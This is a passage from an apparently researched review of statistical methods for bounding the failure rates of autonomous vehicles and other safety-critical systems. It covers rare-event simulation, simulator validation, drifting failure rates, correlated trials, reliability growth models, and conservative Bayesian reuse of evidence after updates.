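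*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the same group's latest version of this approach. It creates danger through human error by making each simulated driver sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle for a while. At every moment, the method searches for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the tested car and makes that vehicle's dangerous moves more probable. The search uses a model of a human driver in place of the tested car, so testers need no access to the car's software, but it will be less efficient at finding mistakes that a human driver would never make.

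In *Part II* (2026), Liu and colleagues apply the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. About 3,500 simulated laps took 936 hours of computing and gave an estimate of 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulations also revealed new faults. In one, the car tried to steer around a vehicle that was entering a small roundabout, then stopped and stayed there. The developers fixed it after the team reported it.

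This system is an easy subject for such a test because it crashes about once in 330 miles. Plain simulation could measure its crash rate to within 30% in about 10,000 miles, but the same measurement would take about 10 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The result shows that the method can find faults, but not how well it works at the low crash rates where testers need it most.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two search methods found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain simulation had found none. Measuring the rate of failures is harder than finding them, because it also requires correct weights.

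### Chosen scenarios and random miles

Carmakers often prefer to test on a list of chosen scenarios, such as cut-ins and unprotected left turns. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that these tests alone don't show how safe a car is, because p also depends on the operational profile. A car that passes 95% of its scenarios could be very safe or very dangerous, depending on how often the other 5% occur on the road.

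Chosen scenarios are not always better for finding faults either. Suppose a car has one fault, which occurs in only one of 100 scenarios, and testers divide their trials equally among them. Scenario testing tries that scenario 100 times as often as random driving would if it makes up 0.01% of real driving, but only a twentieth as often if it makes up 20%. Zhao and colleagues give examples of both kinds for a car with a single fault and conclude that neither method is always better. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one that causes failures often.

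Every test case for an automated driving system is expensive to rebuild, whether on a track with dummy vehicles or in a simulator. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to select a small set of cases that includes rare scenarios while keeping the right proportions. From about 56,000 recorded 15-second stretches of American driving, including 90 crashes, the method picks 118 cases that cover both unusual and common situations. It then weights the cases so that together they resemble the full set.

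Even so, if the cases were a random sample, 118 passes would only put the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate at about 2.5%. A stricter limit requires assuming that the car behaves similarly in the hundreds of recorded stretches that each case represents on average. Qian and colleagues also assume that some untested situations are safe. They leave out crashes that involve no other vehicle, partly because their radar data can't describe them and partly because they expect automated cars to avoid the human errors that cause most of them.

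### Checking the simulator

A simulated crash rate is only useful if the car would crash about as often on real roads. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) distinguishes realism in how each crash develops from realism in how common each type of crash is. A simulator could produce the right share of rear-end collisions even if its drivers brake at the wrong moment.

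Liu and colleagues adjusted the frequency of simulated human errors until the mix of crashes resembled that in police records. Their simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan data. The match is reassuring, but it partly results from the adjustment, and it concerns crashes between human drivers, so it is weak evidence of how people behave around a driverless car. The test also gave the car the exact position of every object instead of making it interpret camera images, so it couldn't reveal a failure to see a pedestrian. Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges for their method.

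Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test of whether simulated and real failure rates agree within a set margin. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road trials (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the data give only 83%. With 4,000 simulations, the confidence rises to 91%, which is still too low. After the testers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 trials (2.9%) and passes.

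The testers then run 50,000 simulations and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval is for the simulated rate. The check allowed the real rate to differ from the simulated one by up to two percentage points, so the real rate could still be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%, and more simulations can't narrow that range.

A simulator is harder to validate against road trials when failures are rare. If a crash occurs once in a million trials, 500 road trials will almost certainly contain none, and so will 500 simulated trials. The observed failure rates will then match, but they would also match if the simulator could not produce the crash at all. Zhao and colleagues accept this and argue that confidence in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and of its development. They have not yet worked out how to combine this evidence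 with the test results.

A less ambitious approach is to measure the simulator's error and subtract it. Testers run real trials, simulate the same situations, and take the average difference. They then simulate many more situations and correct the average result by that amount. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses this method for robots, and *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a similar one for cars. In *Sim2Val*, combining 138 real drives through intersections with simulations gave as precise an estimate of how close the car came to other objects as 807 real drives alone would have given.

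That works well for a distance, which every drive provides, but much less well for crashes, because nearly all the measured differences would be zero. If the simulator leaves out some kind of failure, 138 real drives without that failure show only that it occurs in at most about 2% of drives.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson et al., 2026) removes the need to simulate the same situations. It trains a neural network to predict real results from whatever data are available, including drives by older versions and in other regions, then corrects the network's predictions with real trials of the current version. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, so a team could reach the same precision with up to 38% fewer real trials. The team would still have to run most of the real trials, and run a new set for each new version.

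### What an update takes back

An update can move the failures to situations that the old test rarely samples. For example, the car that hits the pedestrian in 1% of cases has a p of 10⁻⁶. If an update fixes this but introduces a fault that causes a failure in 1 of 100,000 ordinary trials, the car fails ten times as often as before. If testers repeat the 2,000-trial test, with half the trials still devoted to the pedestrian, there is a 99% chance that they will see no failures and conclude that the update made the car safer.

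Testers therefore have to search again. O'Kelly and colleagues did so when they switched to a second driving program, which used camera images. They kept the settings of their search method, and the new search took 20,000 simulations instead of 500,000, although each ran about 15 times more slowly. Feng and colleagues, however, tested a second simulated car in the traffic they had trained for the first and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests than usual. Some dangers, such as a sudden cut-in, are probably difficult for most cars. But an update that creates an unusual weakness matters most, and one successful transfer is little evidence that the same traffic would expose that weakness.

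Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, studied how much of an old search for failures testers can reuse on a new version of a system. As a system learns, some failures disappear and others require more specific conditions, so each version is harder to test than the last. In one experiment, a car's blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions. Continuing the old search on the new version often did worse than starting from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer did better by combining several old searches with a new one and learning where each old search was still useful. Their test problems were very simple, with one pedestrian and one car, or two agents on a grid.

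A change in the environment can require fewer new trials. If only the frequencies of the situations change, testers can keep their results and recalculate the weights. Suppose a school opens, and the pedestrian now appears in 1 of 1,000 trials. The 300 successful stops then support a weaker limit of 10⁻⁵ on the contribution to p, but another 2,700 successful stops would restore the old limit.

If the situations change, testers have to check the simulator again. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* gives the example of engineers who calculate safe starting distances and speeds for a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the car can brake at only 3, some starting points near the edge of the supposedly safe range lead to a collision. A simulator with the wrong braking figure would not show this, however many trials it ran. An update to the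 car can also require a new check, for example if the car starts to rely on cameras and the simulator's images are less realistic than its radar signals.

The savings can still be very large. With 12 versions a year in four regions, ordinary sampling would need 144 million trials a year to support a failure limit of one in a million for each version in each region. If each of these 48 cases takes 20,000 simulations to find one dangerous situation and 300 to test it, they need just under a million simulations in total. Checking the simulator with 500 road trials per region every season adds 8,000 trials. But 8,000 trials are far too few to reveal a one-in-a-million failure that the simulator leaves out, so the safety claim would depend on the simulator being right about events that nobody has compared with reality.

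## Why a changing failure rate undermines the usual statistics

Suppose a system has completed 30,000 trials without a failure. If p stayed the same throughout, the rule of three puts it at or below one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If p changed along the way, trial i had its own failure probability pᵢ, and the chance of a clean record was

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ e^(−n × p̄)

where p̄ is the average of the n probabilities. The right-hand side falls to 5% when p̄ is 3/n. So the rule of three survives, but only as a limit on the average of p over the record. Whoever uses the system next cares about p now.

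A system's average failure probability can differ greatly from its current one. If a system never fails in its first 29,900 trials and a change then makes it fail 1% of the time, it still has a 37% chance of getting through the next 100 trials without a failure. Its average failure probability over all 30,000 trials is about 3 in 100,000, well within the limit of 1 in 10,000, but its current failure probability is 100 times the limit.

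Butler and Finelli warned that a p that varies with time takes even more testing than a constant one. They were considering a computer whose p depends on how far a flight has progressed. Testers can recreate the fifth hour of a flight as often as necessary, but if a system's p drifts with the calendar, they can't repeat a given moment and may get only one trial at it.

### The same car in worse weather

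Current p can move away from the average even if nobody changes the system. Imagine a car with frozen software that fails on one trial in a million in dry weather and on one in 1,000 in snow. In autumn, snow makes up 1% of trials:

p = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

In winter it makes up 20%:

p = 0.80 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.20 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁴

The overall failure probability has risen about 18-fold, although the car drives exactly as it did before.

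If 29,000 of the 30,000 trials take place in autumn and the last 1,000 in winter, the car has a 59% chance of a clean record, and so of passing the test. The test should pass an unsafe system at most 5% of the time, but this car's p is twice the one-in-10,000 limit when it passes.

An assessor who recorded the weather could instead calculate a valid bound. If all of the roughly 490 recorded trials in snow passed without a failure, the car fails in at most about 0.6% of such trials. Snow could then contribute up to 0.12% to p in winter, which is 12 times the limit that the assessor wanted to claim.

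### Why some limit on change is needed

If the failure rate p can jump by any amount between trials, past trials place no limit on its next value. A system that has been perfect for a million trials and is certain to fail on the next one has the same record as a system that will never fail. A procedure for bounding p that errs at most 5% of the time, whatever the system, must allow for both, so it can usually report only that p is at most 1.

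Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, make the same point about learning. Their learner has to predict yes or no on each trial. If an adversary sets the right answer by tossing a coin before each trial, earlier answers give no information about the next one, and no algorithm can expect to be right more than half the time. Helmbold and Long therefore assume that the rule that determines the right answer changes slowly. A safety assessor has to make and defend a similar assumption.

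### The floor that drift imposes

Let the drift rate, Δ, be the most that p can change from one trial to the next. Then p was at least (p now − jΔ) on the trial j steps ago, and its average over the last W trials was at least about (p now − WΔ/2). If those W trials were independent and free of failures, the average is at most 3/W, with 95% confidence. Putting the two together gives

p now ≤ 3/W + WΔ/2

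A longer window reduces 3/W, the allowance for chance, but increases WΔ/2, the allowance for drift. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

W = √(6/Δ), where the bound is p now ≤ √(6Δ)

This is a floor, because no amount of further clean testing at the same drift rate can lower it. The table shows how slow the drift has to be for a given claim:

| Claimed limit on current p | Largest drift rate per trial | Best window |
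|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 600 trials |
| 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 60,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 600 million |

The window is always twice as long as the rule of three requires for a fixed system, and p can change by at most the claimed limit over that window. A limit ten times lower therefore requires a window ten times as long and allows a tenth of the change, so p must drift a hundred times more slowly. To claim a limit of one in 10,000, an assessor must already know that p could not have risen from zero to one in 10,000 during the last 60,000 trials.

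Older trials do not improve the bound because, in the worst case, p was zero until the window began and has risen by Δ on every trial since. A system cannot fail while p is zero, so its successes before the window are no evidence about what happened afterwards. If Δ is one in a million, for example, only the last 2,450 trials count, and the best bound is about one in 400. An assessor who applied the rule of three to a million clean trials would claim a bound of three in a million, about 800 times lower.

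Drift per trial also depends on how quickly trials are run. If p changes with the seasons or the traffic, running more trials per day leaves less time for p to change between them. Running four times as many per day halves the floor, which gives large fleets an advantage. To show that driverless cars currently cause no more than 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, the best window is 550 million miles. The fleet of 100 cars in Kalra and Paddock's example would need 25 years to drive that far, while 10,000 cars would need three months. It is much easier to believe that p barely changes over three months than over 25 years. But if p changes because the system learns from every trial, running trials faster also makes p change faster, so the floor stays the same.

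The 5% error rate holds only if the assessor chooses the window's length and final trial in advance, even when there is no drift. Suppose a system has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each trial, and the assessor keeps testing after each failure until the last 30,000 trials contain none. The assessor has an 81% chance of finding such a run within 300,000 trials.

### Where a drift rate could come from

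We cannot estimate Δ from a record with no failures, because the record could look the same whether p was constant or rising slowly from zero. Even a longer record with some failures is only weak evidence for a value of Δ. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which the accident rate of driverless cars appeared constant over time, but they do not take this as grounds for assuming a constant rate. They are right not to, because chance variation can easily hide a change in the rate when there are few accidents.

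For a frozen system, the assessor can try to limit how much p could have drifted by measuring how the environment has changed. Every trial shows the weather, whether or not it ends in failure, so the share of trials in snow is much easier to measure than p. But that share alone gives a very loose limit. Between autumn and winter it rose by 19 percentage points, while p rose by only 0.019 points. To work out the change in p from the change in snow, the assessor needs to know how often the car fails in snow, which again requires trials in snow.

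One could compare the system's behaviour before and after an update. If the two versions act differently in at most a share s of trials, the update can change the failure rate p by at most s. These comparisons are easy to make because nobody has to judge which version was right. But if the system updates after every trial and the claimed failure rate is one in 10,000, s must be no more than 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is so small that the system would hardly be learning. Showing with 95% confidence that a single update stays within this limit takes about 1.8 billion comparisons without a difference.

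### What learning theory adds

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off since the early 1990s, for a learner that must keep predicting well while its examples change. The learner picks a rule from some class, and the VC dimension, d, measures how flexible that class is. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, proved an upper limit on the learner's error rate that falls as d/t, where t is the number of examples, and then settles at a level proportional to the square root of the drift rate. The bound from a clean test record likewise falls as 3/n and then stops at √(6Δ).

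Helmbold and Long showed that a learner can keep its error rate below ε if drift is at most about ε²/d, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For two common classes of rule, they proved that no algorithm can tolerate drift of a higher order, regardless of computing power. Their own method ignores examples beyond a certain age, keeping a window roughly proportional to d/ε. These results closely resemble the table above, where the tolerable drift is the square of the claimed limit divided by six.

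The squared term depends on examples without noise. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) showed that the tolerable drift is only of order ε³/d when even the best rule in the class makes mistakes. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) covers the equivalent case for an assessor who wants to know the current error rate of one fixed model. If errors are common, the uncertainty from W trials shrinks only as 1/√W. Balancing that against a drift of WΔ gives a window of about Δ^(−2/3) and an estimation error of about Δ^(1/3), which is the best possible order. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) reaches the same cube root for noisy examples and rules that separate two kinds of case with a flat boundary.

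The difference is large when drift is slow. At a drift rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, the square-root floor is one in 10,000, while the cube root is about 12 in 10,000, before any constants. Safety claims can reach the lower floor because failures are rare. The error bound that Han and colleagues use has one term that shrinks as 1/√W and another that shrinks as 1/W. The 1/√W term is proportional to the standard deviation of the results, which is close to zero if nearly every trial succeeds. This does not help an assessor who wants to track a failure rate of one in ten.

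Choosing any of these windows requires knowing Δ. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an algorithm that doesn't need it. The algorithm starts with the most recent observation and keeps doubling the window. At each step, it compares the averages over the shorter and longer windows, and it stops when they differ by more than chance would explain. Its error is at most a constant factor times that of the best window, plus a very small extra term. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

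The method also performs better when drift is less harmful than Δ implies. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, conditions change by Δ at every step but alternate between states, so they are never more than Δ from today's conditions and the algorithm can use the whole record. A clean safety record can also be used in full if p stays within a band of width B, because current p is then at most 3/n + B, however long the record.

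Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, obtain a similar guarantee with wavelets. Their method splits a record into averages and differences between neighbouring stretches, drops the differences small enough to be noise, and estimates the latest value from the rest. Some wavelets can also follow more complex trends, where a plain average of recent trials would lag behind.

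This improves estimation, but it does not give a safety assessor the number the case needs. It guarantees only that the estimate is nearly as good as one from the best window. How good that is depends on the unknown drift, which Mazzetto and Upfal say is often impossible to estimate. The problem is worse when the record contains no failures. Every average is then zero, so the algorithm finds no difference and keeps doubling the window until it runs out of data. It ends up averaging over all the old successes, including those from before p began to rise.

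Letting the data choose the window also requires a larger allowance for chance. For a clean record of 60,000 trials, the formula that Han and colleagues use gives about 42/W at 95% confidence, compared with 3/W for a single window fixed in advance. This is partly because their allowance has to hold for every possible window at once.

Some recent results that help a system learn in changing conditions don't help anyone assess its safety. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, point out that conditions can change a great deal without changing the best rule. In their example, random noise in the data grows until its variance is more than 20 times its starting value. The best prediction stays the same, so the learner can safely use all its old data, but the average error of that prediction grows with the noise. Similarly, if roads become more dangerous in a way that no driver can do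 anything about, a self-driving car has nothing new to learn, but its old safety record understates its current risk.

### Trials that influence one another

The floor of √(6Δ) also assumes that trials are independent, which is doubtful when conditions change. Snow comes in spells, so a failure in snow is often followed by another trial in snow. If the assessor does not record the weather, failures will seem to cluster for no reason.

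Salako and Zhao model clustered failures using λ, the chance that the trial after a failure also fails. When the failure rate p is small, the probability of n clean trials is about e^(−n(1−λ)p), so a clean record has to be 1/(1 − λ) times as long as it would with independent trials to support the same limit on p. If λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and supporting a limit of one in 10,000 takes 300,000 clean trials instead of 30,000.

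Nobody knows λ in practice, so Salako and Zhao ask what happens if the assessor merely has doubts. Their three assessors are 60%, 63% and 83% confident, before testing, that p is at most one in 10,000. Each also gives a 5% probability to positive correlation, in which failures tend to follow failures. As trials without failure accumulate, the lowest confidence compatible with these beliefs rises to a peak and then falls towards zero for all three assessors.

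A toy case shows how success can reduce confidence. Suppose two assessors are each 75% sure that a system is good, meaning that its failures are independent and each trial has a one in 100,000 chance of failure. Both see a 25% chance that the system is bad, with a failure probability just above one in 10,000 per trial. The first assessor assumes that a bad system's failures would also be independent. The second is more sceptical and assigns 5 of the 25 percentage points to a bad system whose failures are perfectly correlated, so that it passes either every trial or none.

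| Clean trials | Confidence that the system is good, with no doubt about independence | The same, with 5% on perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Even the good system should fail about ten times in a million trials. If it never does, the only explanation left to the assessor is that the trials were not independent.

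Even a small doubt about whether trials are independent can greatly weaken the claim they support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) calculates the upper limit on p, the probability of failure per trial, that an assessor can claim with 99% posterior confidence after 100,000 trials without a failure. The limit is 4.7 in 100,000 if the assessor is certain that the trials are independent. It rises to one in ten, about 2,000 times higher, if the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35%.

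Two things can keep confidence from collapsing. The first is a real possibility that the system has no faults, because a faultless system would also produce an endless clean record. With a 70% prior belief that the system is faultless and a 5% belief that trials are positively correlated, confidence that the failure rate is within the limit of one in 10,000 rises towards 93% but never exceeds it. That prior may suit a simple reactor protection system, but Salako and Zhao do not expect driverless cars to be faultless, because they rely on imperfect machine learning. The second is a few failures. An isolated failure among many successes shows that the trials are not perfectly correlated, so confidence can then grow towards certainty, but each failure greatly increases the number of clean trials needed afterwards.

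The worst case places the assessor's doubt on perfectly correlated trials with a p just above the limit. Few assessors would believe in that combination, but some ordinary mistakes closely resemble it. If the check for failures is broken, or the testers' random process never generates the difficult cases, the trials will show no failures however bad the system is. More trials of the same kind will not expose either mistake, so the assessor has to rule them out by other means.

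Salako and Zhao's model still holds p and λ constant, so it cannot represent software updates or seasonal weather. They suggest that when failure probabilities change over time, assessors should state the chance of no failures over a given stretch of future use instead of a single p. The drift floor can be restated this way if the trials are independent. If Δ is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and a system has completed 60,000 trials without a failure, it has at least a 90% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one, at 95% confidence. Over the next 60,000 trials, p could keep rising, and the same evidence is compatible with an average of nine failures.

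## Using evidence from before a change

The drift floor allows for p rising a little on every trial, but often the assessor knows that the change came all at once, when the maker released an update or opened a service in a new city. If A is the situation before the change and B is the situation after it, the assessor can discard A's record, count all of it towards B, extrapolate a trend from many earlier versions, or carry over part of A's record, with the size of that part depending on how likely it is that the change did no harm.

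### Discarding the record or keeping all of it

According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They find this too strict because a small change can make a system far less reliable but rarely does, so the old record remains relevant, if a little less so. Discarding it is also wasteful. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, point out that A may have years of operation behind it, while tests of B before release usually provide far less evidence.

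Counting every old trial towards B assumes that B is certainly no worse than A. Even a modest doubt about that can outweigh everything else. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but who allows a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The probability of failure on the next mission is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

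This total is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. If the doubt concerns the update, more driving with the old version won't reduce it. Strigini's remedy is a backup claim, a weaker limit on the failure rate that other evidence supports even if the main claim is wrong. If the assessor could show that the system fails at most once in 10,000 missions even then, the total would drop to about one in 100,000.

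### Extrapolating the trend

Engineers often test a program until it fails, fix the fault, and test again. If the fixes work, the gaps between failures get longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these gaps and extends it to estimate p for the latest version, which has had little testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this on a program called A1, one of six from an earlier experiment. The table gives its failure probability per input at each of the first six fixes, with the values on their fitted line:

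| Fix | Measured failure probability | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

The line is straight on a logarithmic scale:

ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415 × (number of the fix)

so each fix divides p by about 4.1. Butler and Finelli's flight control system needs a p of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted line, bug 23 appears at a rate of 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and bug 24 at 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the engineers have to find and remove 23 bugs. Bug 23 alone would take about 10¹⁴ inputs to appear, or 340,000 years at a tenth of a second each. For the other five programs, the wait for the last necessary bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

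For A1, direct testing would take 1.14 million years, and the growth model only reduces that to about a third. The saving is small because the last bug that matters causes failures only slightly more often than the requirement allows, so finding it takes nearly as long as measuring the required rate. Even for a system that handles one input a minute and is tested a thousand times faster than real time, Butler and Finelli calculate waits of 19 to 66 years.

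They assumed for the sake of argument that the fitted line holds for all later fixes. The data for A1 give little reason to expect that. Most of the improvement came from the first two fixes, and between the third and the sixth, each fix divided p by only about 1.5. At that pace, the program would need about 65 more fixes instead of 17. The choice between the line and the slower pace also affects more modest claims. For the next bug, the fitted line predicts a p of 6 in 100,000, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000, while the slower pace predicts 5 in 10,000, which exceeds it.

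Growth models do better when failures are common. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight of them to the 528 disengagements Waymo recorded over 51 months. A disengagement is an event in which control passes from the car to its human driver. After each one, the models predicted how far the cars would drive before the next. Most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, but the researchers could correct much of this by adjusting each model for its own past errors. Most of the adjusted models then gave similar medians, of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such a forecast helps a company plan its road tests.

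It doesn't show that the latest version is safe. Zhao and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that a trend of growing reliability does not make every update an improvement. Suppose each update has a 90% chance of halving p and a 10% chance of multiplying it by ten. Ten updates, nine good and one bad, reduce p about 50-fold, and a plot of the failures would show impressive progress. Yet the next update raises p by 45% on average:

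0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45

If the latest update is bad, the prediction stays the same until failures start to happen earlier than predicted. When those failures are fatal crashes, the assessment should have prevented them.

Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger, because drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes fail to notice a danger. As cars improve, their drivers may trust them more and pay less attention, so disengagements could become rarer partly because drivers miss more dangers. Zhao and colleagues do think growth models can legitimately supply prior beliefs if, for example, predictions made with 99% confidence have proved correct about 99% of the time, but few people have checked whether they have.

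### Reasoning from the worst prior

A Bayesian assessor needs a prior, but can rarely justify a complete one. Evidence about a system's design might support the statement "I am 90% sure that p is below this value", but it won't determine how that 90% is spread over the values below. Assessors often use a standard curve that makes the mathematics easy. The choice of curve has little effect when there are many failures, because the data then outweigh the prior, but it can determine the result when there are few or none.

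In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of these priors gives.

In Zhao and colleagues' driverless-car example, the claim is that the car's fatality rate is no higher than L, the rate for human drivers. The makers' goal, g, is a hundredth of L. Before any road tests, the assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets this goal. The car then drives n miles without a fatality.

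To find the worst prior, consider first the cars that meet the goal. The prior should make them as unlikely as possible to produce the clean record, so it gives them all the highest p they can have, which is g. Next, take the remaining probability, 1 − θ. Any of it placed between g and L would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. It goes just above L, because among the cars that are not safe enough, those are the most likely to have a clean record. This leaves two points, with probability θ at g and 1 − θ just above L. Bayes' theorem then gives

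posterior confidence = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

For 95% confidence, the required distance is approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (L − g)

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | 0 |

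An assessor who starts with even odds needs almost the classical 275 million miles. One who starts 90% confident needs only 69 million to reach 95%. A car just worse than a human driver has a 47% chance of covering that distance without a fatality, so a fatality-free drive only halves the assessor's doubt, from 10% to 5%. The final confidence depends mainly on whatever justified the initial 90%.

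However far the car drives, this method never supports a limit stricter than g, because the stated belief is consistent with every good car being exactly at g. To claim a stricter limit, the assessor needs a further belief, supported by its own evidence.

If there has been one fatality, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, still with 90% prior confidence. A classical test that allows one fatality requires only 435 million. The formula requires more because it uses the worst prior, which depends on the data. After a fatality, the worst prior is that a car that meets the goal would be almost perfect, with one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible given that tyres and engines can fail. Such a car would hardly ever have had the fatality, so under this prior the fatality is strong evidence that the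 car does not meet the goal.

### Carrying miles over to a new version

To use A's record as evidence about B, the assessor needs a belief about how the two are related. Zhao and colleagues express this belief as the probability φ that B's p is no higher than A's. The assessor has no separate belief about whether B meets the goal. The same calculation applies whether B is new software or a new city.

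The worst prior now has three points, each a pair of failure probabilities:

| Version A | Version B | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the goal | Exactly at the goal | θ + φ − 1 |
| Just worse than a human driver | Just worse than a human driver | 1 − θ |
| Almost perfect | Just worse than a human driver | 1 − φ |

Miles driven in A without a fatality are evidence against the middle row, because a bad A would probably have had a fatality eventually. Only miles in B can be evidence against the bottom row, where A is excellent but the update ruined it.

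Suppose θ is 90% and A has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, just enough for 95% confidence in A. The next table shows what this is worth for B:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Confidence in B before any driving | After A's 69 million miles | Further miles B needs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 89% | 94% | 19 million |
| 80% | 70% | 74% | 177 million |

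Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as around 170 million. This looks paradoxical because B needs far more miles than A did, even though A has an excellent record and B is probably at least as safe. It would seem better to ignore A's record and assess B from scratch.

Most of the difference comes from how confident the assessor is in B at the start. An assessor who judges B from scratch and asks for only 69 million miles must already be 90% sure that B meets the goal. Here the assessor knows about B only through A, and being 90% confident in A and 80% confident in the change guarantees only 70% confidence in B. Starting from 70% without A's record, B would need 194 million miles, so A's 69 million miles reduce the requirement by about 17 million. With 99% confidence in the change, they reduce it by 60 million.

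An assessor with direct evidence about B should also use it. If that evidence supports the same 90% belief that B meets the goal, the formulas of Salako and colleagues reduce the 177 million miles to about 81 million. Oddly, that is still more than the 69 million B would need if A had never existed. Some of the priors compatible with these beliefs pair a good B with an A that fails on every trial. A's first successful mile rules that pair out, which lowers the probability of a good B from 90% to 89%.

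### When the old record is too good

More success in A can also increase the number of miles B needs. With 80% confidence in the change, A's record helps most at about 358 million miles, when B still needs 161 million of its own. Beyond that point, B's requirement rises again, to about 258 million miles after 10 billion clean miles in A and about 1.2 billion after 100 billion.

Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case. A car that exactly meets the goal has about one fatality per 9 billion miles. If A drives 100 billion miles without a fatality, it is probably much better than the goal. In the worst prior, the only A that much better than the goal is almost perfect, and it is paired with a bad B. More fatality-free miles by A therefore make that pair more probable.

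Few people who believe in an update would accept this pairing. They usually mean that B is probably no worse than A, however good A turns out to be. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini call this unconditional improvement and show that it removes both oddities. A longer clean record in A then keeps raising confidence in B towards a ceiling, which is φ if B has no trials of its own. An assessor who is 99% sure of the improvement could therefore reach 95% confidence in B without driving it, if A's clean record is long enough. An assessor who is only 92% sure would still need about 47 million miles from B, even if A had driven for ever. The proof covers only the limit of an endless record, so it doesn't establish how many miles A needs.

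*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the usual practice of reusing old evidence either entirely or not at all, and gives a smaller example. An assessor wants to use an unchanged car's record from the winter half of the year to support a claim about the summer half in the same city. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to claim at most one in 1,000. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the example assumes 90% confidence that the car does no worse in summer. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

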